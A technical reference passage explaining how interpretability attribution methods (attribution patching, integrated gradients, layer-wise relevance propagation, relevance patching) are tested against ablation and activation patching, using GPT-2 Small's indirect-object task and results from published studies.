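# Testing Attributions to Internal Model Components Against Ablation and Activation Patching

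## Component scores and the interventions that test them

Attribution methods for neural networks give each internal component of a model a score, which is meant to measure how much that component contributed to a particular output. Researchers test these scores by changing a component, rerunning the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes by the amount expected from its score.

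GPT-2 Small, like a human reader, completes "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a ring to" with "Mary". OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and researchers still study its internals because it is small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Suppose an attribution method gives head 9 in layer 9 a score of −1.2 on this sentence (an invented figure). Read literally, the score means that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" would fall by 1.2 if the head's output were replaced with the one it produces when Mary is the giver. Anyone who has the model's weights can test whether this is true by making the replacement.

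The sentence comes from indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each sentence names two people, then names one of them again as the giver, and the model has to supply the other name. The task suits this testing because the right answer is a single token and because experimenters can generate sentences from templates, changing only the names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task for these reasons.

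The **metric** is the single number, computed from the model's output, whose change the experimenter wants to explain. A language model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the usual metric here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, but its mean probability was only 49% because other words also receive some probability. The choice of metric therefore determines what counts as a contribution. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, though it may well raise the probability of "Mary".

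### Components and latent concepts

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each input token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. An attention head brings in information from other positions. It uses the softmax function to compute positive weights that sum to one over the current and earlier tokens, then takes a weighted sum of what it copies from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a row of neurons with a nonlinear activation function. Before each of these components, and again before the logits, a normalisation step subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Softmax, the activation function and normalisation are the model's nonlinear steps, and most errors in attribution scores come from one of them.

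A **component** here is any internal part whose activation (the value or vector it produces on a given input) an experimenter can replace. This includes an attention head, the output of an MLP, one neuron inside it, one channel of an image network, or the residual stream at one position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, and the experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model. Counting a head once per sentence gives a different list of scores from counting it separately at each token.

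Researchers can also add components that are not in the model's original architecture. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent with its own activation, and an error term accounts for the difference between the sum and the original vector. Researchers hope that a latent will correspond to one recognisable concept more often than a neuron does.

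In this reference, a **latent concept** is a component, or a direction in activation space, that someone takes to represent a feature people recognise, such as fur. Work on image networks usually treats each channel as one concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adopts this convention and acknowledges that it is a simplification. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) still treats each filter as one concept, in a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

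### Patching, ablation and the exact effect

**Activation patching** needs an **original input**, which is the one to explain, and a **patch input**, which is a matched input that differs in the respect under study. For the sentence about the ring, a suitable patch input is "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. Mary gave a ring to", where the right answer becomes "John". In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) built 100 pairs on this pattern, swapping giver and receiver and keeping the other tokens fixed.

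The experimenter runs the model on the patch input and saves the activation of the component. Then the model runs on the original input, and when the computation reaches the component, the saved activation overwrites the one that the model has just computed. Everything downstream runs as normal on the altered value. Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the patch input, *n* for the component and *m* for the metric. The **exact effect** of the component is

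I(n) = m(x, with n set to its value on x′) − m(x)

or, in words, the metric after the intervention minus the metric before it. If the logit difference for head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) goes from 3.5 to 2.6, the exact effect is −0.9, and the score of −1.2 had the right sign but overshot by a third. A negative effect marks a component that was supporting the right answer. Positive effects occur too: Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that write against the correct name, so that patching their direct contribution to the output raises the logit difference. For a result about the task and not about one sentence, experimenters average over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues then keep only the size of the average and drop the sign.

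Patching also works in the other direction, placing activations from the original run into the patch run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the direction in the formula above noising. They stress that the two are not symmetric, because noising shows which activations the model needs to keep its behaviour, while denoising shows which ones are enough to restore it. Exact effects in this reference are noising effects unless stated otherwise.

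An exact effect is relative to its patch input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on that prompt hold many facts, including that the text is English and the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt picks out the components that carry the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out those that carry the landmark. A component with the same activation on both inputs gets an exact effect of zero, however much the model depends on it. In the ring sentence, a head that signals only "a name comes next" would therefore be missed.

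**Ablation** is the wider family of interventions that remove a component's information. The members differ in what they put in its place.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Everything the component carried, including its usual average level |
| Mean | The component's average over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies across that set |
| Resample | The component's value on another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs |

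Noising with a matched patch input is resample ablation with a carefully chosen "other input". Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to zero ablation for their circuit. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model uses to solve the task. The section "Measuring agreement with exact activation patching" gives measurements of how much the choice of ablation can change a verdict on a score.

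Scores are useful because measuring exact effects requires a separate rerun of the model for every component and every pair of inputs. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, which need 14,400 reruns over 100 pairs. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and rerunning the model for each one is impractical. Attribution patching, the approximation that needs the least compute, scores all these activations with two forward passes and one backward pass. The next section explains attribution patching, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

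### One component or a whole set

We may want a score to predict the answer to either of two questions. The single-component question is how the metric changes when this component alone changes and all the others start from their original state. The answer is the exact effect. The set question is how the metric changes when many components change together. To measure this, the experimenter overwrites all of them in the same run and again subtracts the metric before the change from the metric after it.

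Scores that are correct for individual components can still mispredict the effect of replacing those components together, because the effects do not have to add up. Suppose two heads carry the same information and the behaviour needs only one of them. Replacing either head alone changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct for each, but replacing both destroys the behaviour. Adding scores can also overestimate the joint effect. If the behaviour needs both heads, replacing either one destroys it, so the sum counts the same loss twice.

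When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's MLP layers one at a time, the model still did the task well unless they removed the first. When they removed all the later MLPs together, it could no longer do the task. Scoring each layer by the effect of removing it alone would have ranked the later layers as nearly irrelevant.

The result was different for gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) intervened on attention heads in several versions of GPT-2 and compared the sum of the single-head effects with the effect of changing all heads at once. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%. Additivity can therefore hold quite well for at least some components and behaviours, and a tester has to measure it case by case.

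Name mover heads, such as 9.9, attend to the correct name and copy it into the output. Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once and expected performance on the task to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally do little of this copying, did it instead. This is called **self-repair**, when later components compensate for one that has been removed. It also affects tests of single components, because an exact effect includes the rest of the model's response to the change. A component can therefore have a small exact effect even if it was contributing a lot. The repair is usually partial, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost component's contribution, which leaves a smaller but still visible effect.

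Testing sets of components also requires choosing which sets to try. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for the task, which has about 67 million subsets. To check that the circuit left nothing out, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for heads whose removal would make the two differ, they found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A reassuring result therefore applies only to the sets tested. Deletion tests, the subject of "Ablation curves and concept flipping", try one nested series of sets, ordered by score.

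### Two lines of work

The two questions come from separate fields. Researchers who explained image classifiers mostly worked on the set question. Their methods produced heatmaps over pixels. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed judging a heatmap by perturbing regions of the image in the heatmap's order of relevance, extending to colour images a procedure that Bach and colleagues had used on binary ones. The procedure became known as pixel flipping. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) presents it as a standard algorithm, in which a steep early fall in the output is evidence for the explanation. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) applied it inside the network by setting channels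 to zero from the most relevant downwards. They called this **concept flipping**, and also ran it in reverse by restoring channels to an emptied layer. Language-model researchers drew instead on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a treatment's direct effect from the part that passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and heads as the intermediate variables. They ran "The nurse said that", gave one neuron the value it takes on "The man said that", and recorded how the odds of "he" against "she" changed. Later work in this tradition includes Wang and colleagues' circuit and then the fast approximations that Kramár and colleagues studied. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined the two traditions in 2025, when they put the propagation rules from image research into a patching formula and tested the result against exact patching.

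Neither the exact effects nor the deletion curve tests whether a latent concept is named accurately. Dreyer and colleagues collect the images on which a channel is most relevant, and a person looks at them and decides what they show, such as fur. The later flipping test uses only the channel's position in the ranking, so renaming the channel "carpet" would change neither the exact effects nor the deletion curve. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* openly uses words like "fur" as stand-ins for the identifiers of network units. If the channel in fact responds to any fine brown texture, perfect agreement between its score and its exact effect will not reveal this, but testing it on pictures of brown texture without fur might.

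## Computing the scores with gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Attribution patching, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all use backpropagation, which is also used to train models. A forward pass computes the metric from the input. A backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse and computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation at once. The gradient at a component is the rate at which the metric changes when the component's activation changes slightly and everything downstream responds. The experimenter keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients for the activations instead of the gradients for the weights, which are used in training.

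### Attribution patching

Write *a* for a component's activation on the original input and *a′* for its activation on the patch input. Over a small enough change the metric moves along a nearly straight line whose slope is the gradient, so the **attribution patching** score is

AtP(n) = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂n, with the gradient taken on the original input

Most components are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose for simplicity that head 9.9 outputs a single number, which falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when Mary becomes the giver, and that the gradient is 0.8. The score is then −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2.

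To get these scores, the experimenter runs the model on the patch input and the original input, saves the activations from both runs, and does one backward pass from the metric on the original run. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* and estimated how much compute it saves. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, however many components there are. Patching each of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute.

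The gradient has to come from the run that the exact test will overwrite. Nanda overwrote activations in the corrupted run with clean ones (denoising), and so took the gradient on the corrupted run. Taking it from the other run gives an estimate of patching in the opposite direction, with the sign reversed.

Because the formula is linear, scores can be added within a layer. The score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score of a head over the whole sentence is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda points out that this doesn't work across layers. A head in layer 7 affects the output partly by changing what a head in layer 8 does, and both scores include that effect, so adding them counts it twice.

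Researchers also apply the formula to edges, the connections between an earlier component and a later one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small at around 10,000, and an exact test would need a separate forward pass for each. The paper scores a component by adding the absolute values of its edge scores, which discards the sign, so the total no longer estimates the component's exact effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), however, uses the name "EAP" for the component formula given above.

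### Integrated gradients

A gradient is computed at one point, so if the metric is flat there, attribution patching gives a score near zero even to a component whose replacement would change the output a great deal. **Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score input features, averages the gradient over a path instead. Researchers have adapted the method to internal components in several ways that give different scores.

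The version closest to activation patching moves one component at a time. The experimenter overwrites the component with the blend a + α(a′ − a), where α runs from 0 to 1, leaves the input and all earlier activations as they were, recomputes everything downstream, and takes the gradient at the blended value. The score is

IG(n) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂m/∂n over α from 0 to 1)

By the chain rule, the metric changes with α at a rate equal to (a′ − a) times the gradient at that α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate over α gives the total change in the metric, which is the exact effect. In practice, the experimenter averages the rate over S values of α, and the score approaches the exact effect as S grows. The experimenter has to recompute the rest of the model at each value, because activations from the original run would give the wrong gradients.

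This version saves no computation over exact patching. With ten points, the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small need 1,440 forward and backward passes through the layers above them, while exact patching needs 144 forward passes. It is useful mainly for checking code, because a large gap between its score and the exact patching effect at high S usually means the experimenter has hooked the wrong activation.

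To save passes, the experimenter can move all the components of a layer together. Using ten points then takes ten forward and backward passes per layer, or 120 for GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers. The same theorem now applies to the whole layer, so the scores add up to the effect of replacing all its components at once. An individual score may no longer match that component's exact effect, because each head's gradient is computed at points where the other heads have moved too. For example, if a behaviour needs two heads together, each head's exact effect is the whole loss of that behaviour, but the shared path splits the loss between them.

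*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version that takes less compute and blends the inputs. A model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer. EAP-IG runs the model on S blends of the two inputs' embeddings, takes the gradient at every component in each run, and multiplies each component's average gradient by the difference a′ − a. The same S runs cover every component in every layer. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, EAP-IG with S = 10 takes as much as about 31 forward passes, compared with four for attribution patching.

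The saving means losing the exactness result. As the embeddings move in a straight line, the activation of a component deep in the model follows a curve set by the earlier layers, but the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the activation's two endpoints. The scores in a hidden layer therefore need not add up to the total change in the metric. Every other component also changes along the path. EAP-IG is best seen as a way to sample gradients away from a point where they are close to zero.

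Two details of EAP-IG's implementation affect comparisons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a formula in which the points where the gradient is taken start at the patch input and stop one step short of the original input. With a single step, the method therefore uses the gradient on the patch input and doesn't reduce to attribution patching. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) blends the edge's own activation instead of the embeddings, so two papers that report EAP-IG scores may have computed different quantities.

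Most of a straight line can lie in flat regions, where averaging more points helps little. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the line with a path called GradPath, built in *k* steps that use the model's gradients to avoid regions where they are close to zero. The score still comes from a finite sum of gradients along the path. Because the path depends on the model, the experimenter has to compute its points one after another, while the points on a straight line are known in advance and can run as one batch. If only one component moves, a bent path would not improve accuracy, because the full integral between two activations is the same along every path. The choice of path matters when many components move together, because it changes how their joint effect is divided among them.

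### Layer-wise relevance propagation

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) needs only the original input. It starts from the value of the metric, divides it among the components that feed the output, divides each component's share among its own inputs, and continues back to the layer that the experimenter wants to read. Suppose neuron *j* adds up its inputs' activations times their weights, so that input *i* contributes a_i w_ij to a sum z_j. If *j* holds relevance R_j, the basic rule gives input *i*

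R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

and the relevance of *i* is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a sum of 3, and the neuron holds a relevance of 3, they receive 4 and −1. The shares again add up to 3. This is **conservation**, and when it holds at every layer, the scores in each layer add up to the metric.

Conservation usually fails slightly in real networks because neurons add a constant bias, which takes a share of the relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use this to check an implementation. With all biases set to zero, the input scores should add up to the logit.

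The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 4 and −3.9 add up to 0.1, so the inputs would receive 40 and −39 times the neuron's relevance. The ε-rule limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator, and the version without the constant is called the 0-rule. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. The choice of rule can matter a lot. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) replaced the ε-rule with the γ-rule in an existing LRP method for the image model ViT-B-16. The method's faithfulness score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 in a test that perturbs the input in order of relevance. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a test result applies to the rules that the experimenter used.

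LRP began as a way to score pixels, but the backward pass produces a score for every hidden neuron along the way. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this to score attention heads in a transformer, stopping the propagation at the layer of interest. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, does the same for the channels of an image network. A channel has one activation at each position in a grid laid over the image, and each of these receives its own relevance. The relevance of the channel is the sum over positions:

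R(channel j) = Σ R(p, q, j), over all rows p and columns q

One backward pass ranks all the channels in a layer. To see where in the image a channel such as "fur" gets its relevance, the experimenter sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero and continues the backward pass down to the pixels. Because relevance is conserved, the heatmap's values add up to the channel's relevance. The experimenter can also add up the values in just one region of the image, or the relevance passing from one channel to another in the layer below. In one bird photograph, a channel that responds to animals on branches passed relevance to lower channels that respond to horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

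Summing a channel's scores over positions keeps their signs, so a channel that supports the class on the animal and counts against it in the background may score close to zero. The matching intervention switches the channel off at every position at once.

### The transformer rules as an edited backward pass

LRP looks like a separate algorithm from backpropagation, but Arras and colleagues prove that the LRP rules in use for transformers amount to an ordinary backward pass through a slightly rewritten model. For linear layers, nothing needs rewriting. Write g_j for the gradient at z_j and suppose that relevance equals value times gradient there, so R_j = z_j g_j. Backpropagation gives input *i* the gradient g_i = Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying both sides by a_i gives

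a_i g_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij g_j = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

which is the 0-rule. Relevance in a linear layer is therefore activation times gradient, and computing it this way avoids the division that made the explicit rule unstable.

The model's nonlinear steps need changes. Deep learning libraries let the experimenter detach a value, which means treating it as a constant in the backward pass. Detaching doesn't change the forward pass, so the rewritten model must produce exactly the same logits as the original, and the experimenter should check that it does.

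**Normalisation.** LRP treats the standard deviation that this step divides by as a constant in the backward pass, which makes the step linear and lets the relevance pass through. Without that change, almost all the relevance would disappear. Doubling every input to the step leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient is zero along the input vector, and activation times gradient sums to about zero. Achtibat and colleagues cite a calculation in which the bias term absorbs 99% of the relevance under common settings.

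**Activation function.** GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input *z* by a gate Φ(z) between 0 and 1. The identity rule detaches the gate, treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, so the neuron's input receives the same relevance as its output. An ordinary gradient also includes a term for how the gate changes with *z*. Older networks often use ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its gate is always 1 or 0, so detaching it doesn't change the gradient.

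In many newer models, including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the MLP multiplies two computed values. Activation times gradient would give each factor the full relevance of the product, doubling the total. The half-rule avoids this by writing the product *uv* as ½uv plus a detached ½uv, which halves both gradients and so gives each factor half the relevance.

**Attention weights.** An attention head also multiplies its attention weights by the values it copies. One common LRP rule detaches the weights, so all the relevance goes to the values. A component that matters only because it affects where a later head attends therefore receives no relevance through that head.

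AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the steering in view. It applies the half-rule to the product of weights and values, so that the weights receive half the relevance. It then has to carry that half back through the softmax. If x_i is an attention score before the softmax, s_i the resulting weight and R_i the weight's relevance, the score receives

x_i × (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

This rule is activation times the ordinary gradient of the softmax, with nothing detached. It doesn't conserve relevance, because softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, and that constant part takes a share of the relevance, much as a bias does. The attention scores are products of query and key vectors, so the half-rule applies to them again.

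The better treatment of attention seems to depend on the model. Arras and colleagues scored the words of sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked how often one of the two top-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. In GPT-2 Small, this happened 73.8% of the time for LRP with detached weights and 70.5% for AttnLRP. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69.0% and 88.4%. They could not explain the difference. The test also compares scores with English grammar rather than with the effects of interventions, so if a model used some other word as its cue, a correct score would look wrong.

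Rewriting the model also computed AttnLRP scores 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a specialised toolbox, depending on the model and the hardware. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid rewriting by applying LRP rules to the tensor operations that the library records during the forward pass. Their 47 rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures. But such a tool does not necessarily reproduce the edited gradient. For an addition, they suggest sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size, so the inputs that contributed 4 and −1 would receive 2.4 and 0.6. These scores still add up to 3, but the second has changed sign.

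### From LRP to relevance patching

Write ρ for the gradient that the edited backward pass produces at a component. Plain LRP multiplies it by the activation, giving *a* · ρ. **Relevance patching** (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, multiplies it by the change in activation:

RelP(n) = (a′ − a) · ρ

RelP differs from attribution patching only in replacing the ordinary gradient with ρ. An experimenter who already has attribution patching code can detach the chosen factors and rerun it with the same amount of compute. However, RelP also requires choosing rules for each architecture.

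The effect of detaching is easiest to see in a model without gated products, such as GPT-2. If the experimenter detached all normalisation scales, activation gates and attention weights, the rest of the model would respond linearly to each component. The RelP score would then equal the exact effect of patching in a copy of the model where those factors stay frozen at their original values. Its error would be the part of the real model's patching effect that comes from changes in those factors.

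Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze less than this. They used the normalisation rule, the identity rule and the 0-rule in all their models, and added the half-rule in Qwen2 and Gemma 2. They used no attention rule, so attention kept its ordinary gradient. Any difference between their RelP and attribution patching scores in GPT-2 therefore comes from the normalisation layers and the activation functions. RelP mostly came closer than attribution patching to the exact effects (see "Measuring agreement with exact activation patching").

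In a ReLU network without normalisation, attention or gated products, the 0-rule gives activation times gradient, so ρ is the ordinary gradient and RelP produces the same scores as attribution patching. If the network also has no biases and the metric is a logit or a difference between logits, the LRP scores in each layer add up exactly to the metric. With biases, LRP still equals activation times gradient unless the implementation redistributes the biases' share of the relevance among the inputs. A small bias-free ReLU network is therefore a convenient test case for new RelP code, because any disagreement with attribution patching must be a bug.

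### Matching the intervention to the baseline

Every score compares the component's activation with a baseline value. In attribution patching and RelP, the baseline is the patch activation *a′*. Activation times gradient has an implicit baseline of zero. Setting *a′* to zero in the attribution patching formula gives −a · ∂m/∂n, which is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. A relevance of 3.0 thus predicts that setting the component to zero will lower the metric by 3.0.

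Testing an accurate score against the wrong intervention can make it look bad. Suppose two components affect the metric in an exactly linear way, both with a gradient of 0.6. The first has an activation of 5.0 on the original input and 4.0 on the patch input; the second has 1.0 and −3.0. Activation times gradient gives them 3.0 and 0.6, which correctly predicts the losses from zero ablation. Attribution patching gives them −0.6 and −2.4, which correctly predicts the effects of patching. The two methods rank the components in opposite orders by magnitude, so a tester who compared the relevance scores with patching effects would wrongly conclude that LRP had failed.

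| Score | Formula | Passes | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | a · ∂m/∂n | 1 forward, 1 backward | Set the component to zero and reverse the sign |
| Plain LRP | a · ρ | 1 forward, 1 backward | Set the component to zero and reverse the sign |
| AtP | (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂n | 2 forward, 1 backward | Set the component to a′ |
| RelP | (a′ − a) · ρ | 2 forward, 1 backward | Set the component to a′ |
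| IG, component alone | (a′ − a) · average gradient | S forward and S backward per component | Set the component to a′ |
| IG, layer together | As above | S forward and S backward per layer | Set the whole layer to its values on x′ and compare with the sum |
| EAP-IG, component scores | As above, with blended embeddings | S forward and S backward, plus 1 forward | Set the component to a′ |

Attribution patching and RelP adapt easily to other kinds of ablation. Mean ablation uses the component's average in place of *a′*. For resample ablation with 20 patch inputs, the gradient on the original input stays the same, so the whole set takes 21 forward passes and one backward pass. Integrated gradients needs a new path for each replacement value. LRP scores suit concept flipping, which sets channels to zero. RelP is the suitable form of LRP for comparison with patching, because both use the same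 replacement.

Published formulas for EAP and EAP-IG don't always use the same baseline. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* writes plain EAP as activation times gradient, with a baseline of zero, but its version of EAP-IG interpolates towards the activation on the corrupted input. If the two scores differ, the cause may be the averaging or the change of baseline, and the comparison can't separate them.

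RelP has a subtler mismatch. For an activation function such as GELU, the detached gate is the slope of the line from zero to the neuron's current value. That slope gives the exact change in output when the neuron's input moves to zero, but RelP uses it to estimate the change when the input moves to the patch value. AttnLRP also mixes reference points. Achtibat and colleagues derive the normalisation rule from an expansion at zero but use the gradient at the actual input for the softmax.

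Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because users must choose a baseline and cannot tell which choice is best without a known right answer. That objection is weaker when the experimenter plans to test the scores by intervention, because the exact test already needs a replacement value, and that value should also be the baseline for the score.

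## Measuring agreement with exact activation patching

A test of attribution scores compares them with the exact effects of the same components. These effects serve as the reference, but they depend on the experimenter's choice of patch input, replacement value, metric, direction of patching and level of detail. Each choice can change which components rank highest, so the same scores may agree well with exact effects measured in one way and poorly with those measured in another.

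### The patch input

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much several of these choices matter. In one experiment, they patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 500 indirect-object sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. When the corrupted sentence differed only in the second mention of the giver, as in the ring sentences, they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

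Heimersheim and Nanda list what various changes pick out in sentences of this kind. For an original that runs "John and Mary … John", the main options are these:

| Patch input | What changes | What the exact effects pick out |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Giver and receiver swap roles | The identity and the position of the right answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names swap places throughout | The identity of the right answer, whose position stays the same |
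| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All components involved in the task |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because a large effect then has few possible explanations, and wide changes for checking that a list of components is complete.

Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effects of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the barely noticeable one from swapping in another landmark.

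Noise may also break the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on ordinary sentences. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the giver, the heads kept this pattern with the names reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Head 0.10, which helps the model notice the repeated name, even appeared harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only where no matching replacement word exists. But they don't claim that noise always exaggerates, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

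### The replacement value

After choosing the inputs, the experimenter has to decide what to replace the component's activation with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that this replacement can harm the model by deleting information it was using or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without the component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

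Patching from a swapped sentence deliberately inserts information that favors the other answer. Suppose one component alone determines whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John", and the model treats the two names symmetrically. Patching that component from the swapped sentence might change the logit difference from 3.5 to −3.5, an exact effect of −7. Replacing it with an average over both sentences would bring the logit difference to about 0, an exact effect of about −3.5. Both values are correct, but only the second estimates the effect of removing the information.

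To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. They call this **optimal ablation**. For a component *n* the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with n set to a, original model) over the task's inputs

where L measures how far the altered model's output is from the original model's. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A randomly drawn replacement has an average loss equal to the average of the losses of many constants, and none of those can be lower than the loss of the best constant. The best constant has no formula, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

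They then measured the effects of 156 components of GPT-2 Small (all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) on the indirect-object task under six kinds of ablation. They used counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison, taking the replacement from the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. The rank correlation with counterfactual effects was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. An attribution score that predicted the zero-ablation effects perfectly would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the counterfactual effects. A correlation that low may result from the choice of replacement value rather than a flaw in the score.

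The sizes of the effects differed even more than the rankings. For the median component, the effect of using the optimal constant was 11.1% of that of zeroing, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. Li and Janson's argument implies that the rest of the damage from these other methods came from the particular value inserted. They accept that their method doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every possible value of a component may carry information that affects the model's output.

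Two details of their set-up are worth copying. GPT-2's attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token stands out, and in their prompts the first token was always the same padding token. They left activations at that position unchanged when zeroing or optimising, since those activations carry no information about the sentence. They also found that averaging separately at each token position can leak information. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the "average" at its last position is just that prompt's own activation, so they pooled the late positions.

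The replacement should depend on the question. A matched patch input suits a question about one difference between two sentences, such as who is giving. The optimal constant suits a question about how much a task needs a component, especially when nobody can write good matched sentences, but it requires a separate optimisation for each component. Mean ablation is a substitute that takes less computation, and it would be the optimal choice if the rest of the model were linear and the loss were squared error. Zeroing matches the baseline of plain LRP and activation times gradient, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do without the component.

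### The metric

Zhang and Nanda also found that using probability as the metric can hide components that work against the right answer. They patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted run (denoising). In the corrupted runs, GPT-2 Small gave the clean prompt's right answer an average probability of 0.03. Patching could lower this only to zero, so no head could have an average effect below −0.03, and the detection threshold was −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two that lower the correct name's logit, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. They detected it with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

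The problem depends on the direction of patching. Noising starts from the original sentence, where Wang and colleagues measured a mean probability of 49% for the right name, so the probability has plenty of room to rise when removing a harmful head raises it.

The metric also affected where the effects seemed to be. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching MLP layers at the subject's last token and at its middle tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. Probability is roughly exponential in the logits, so the effect of a given logit change depends on the starting probability. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to one logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

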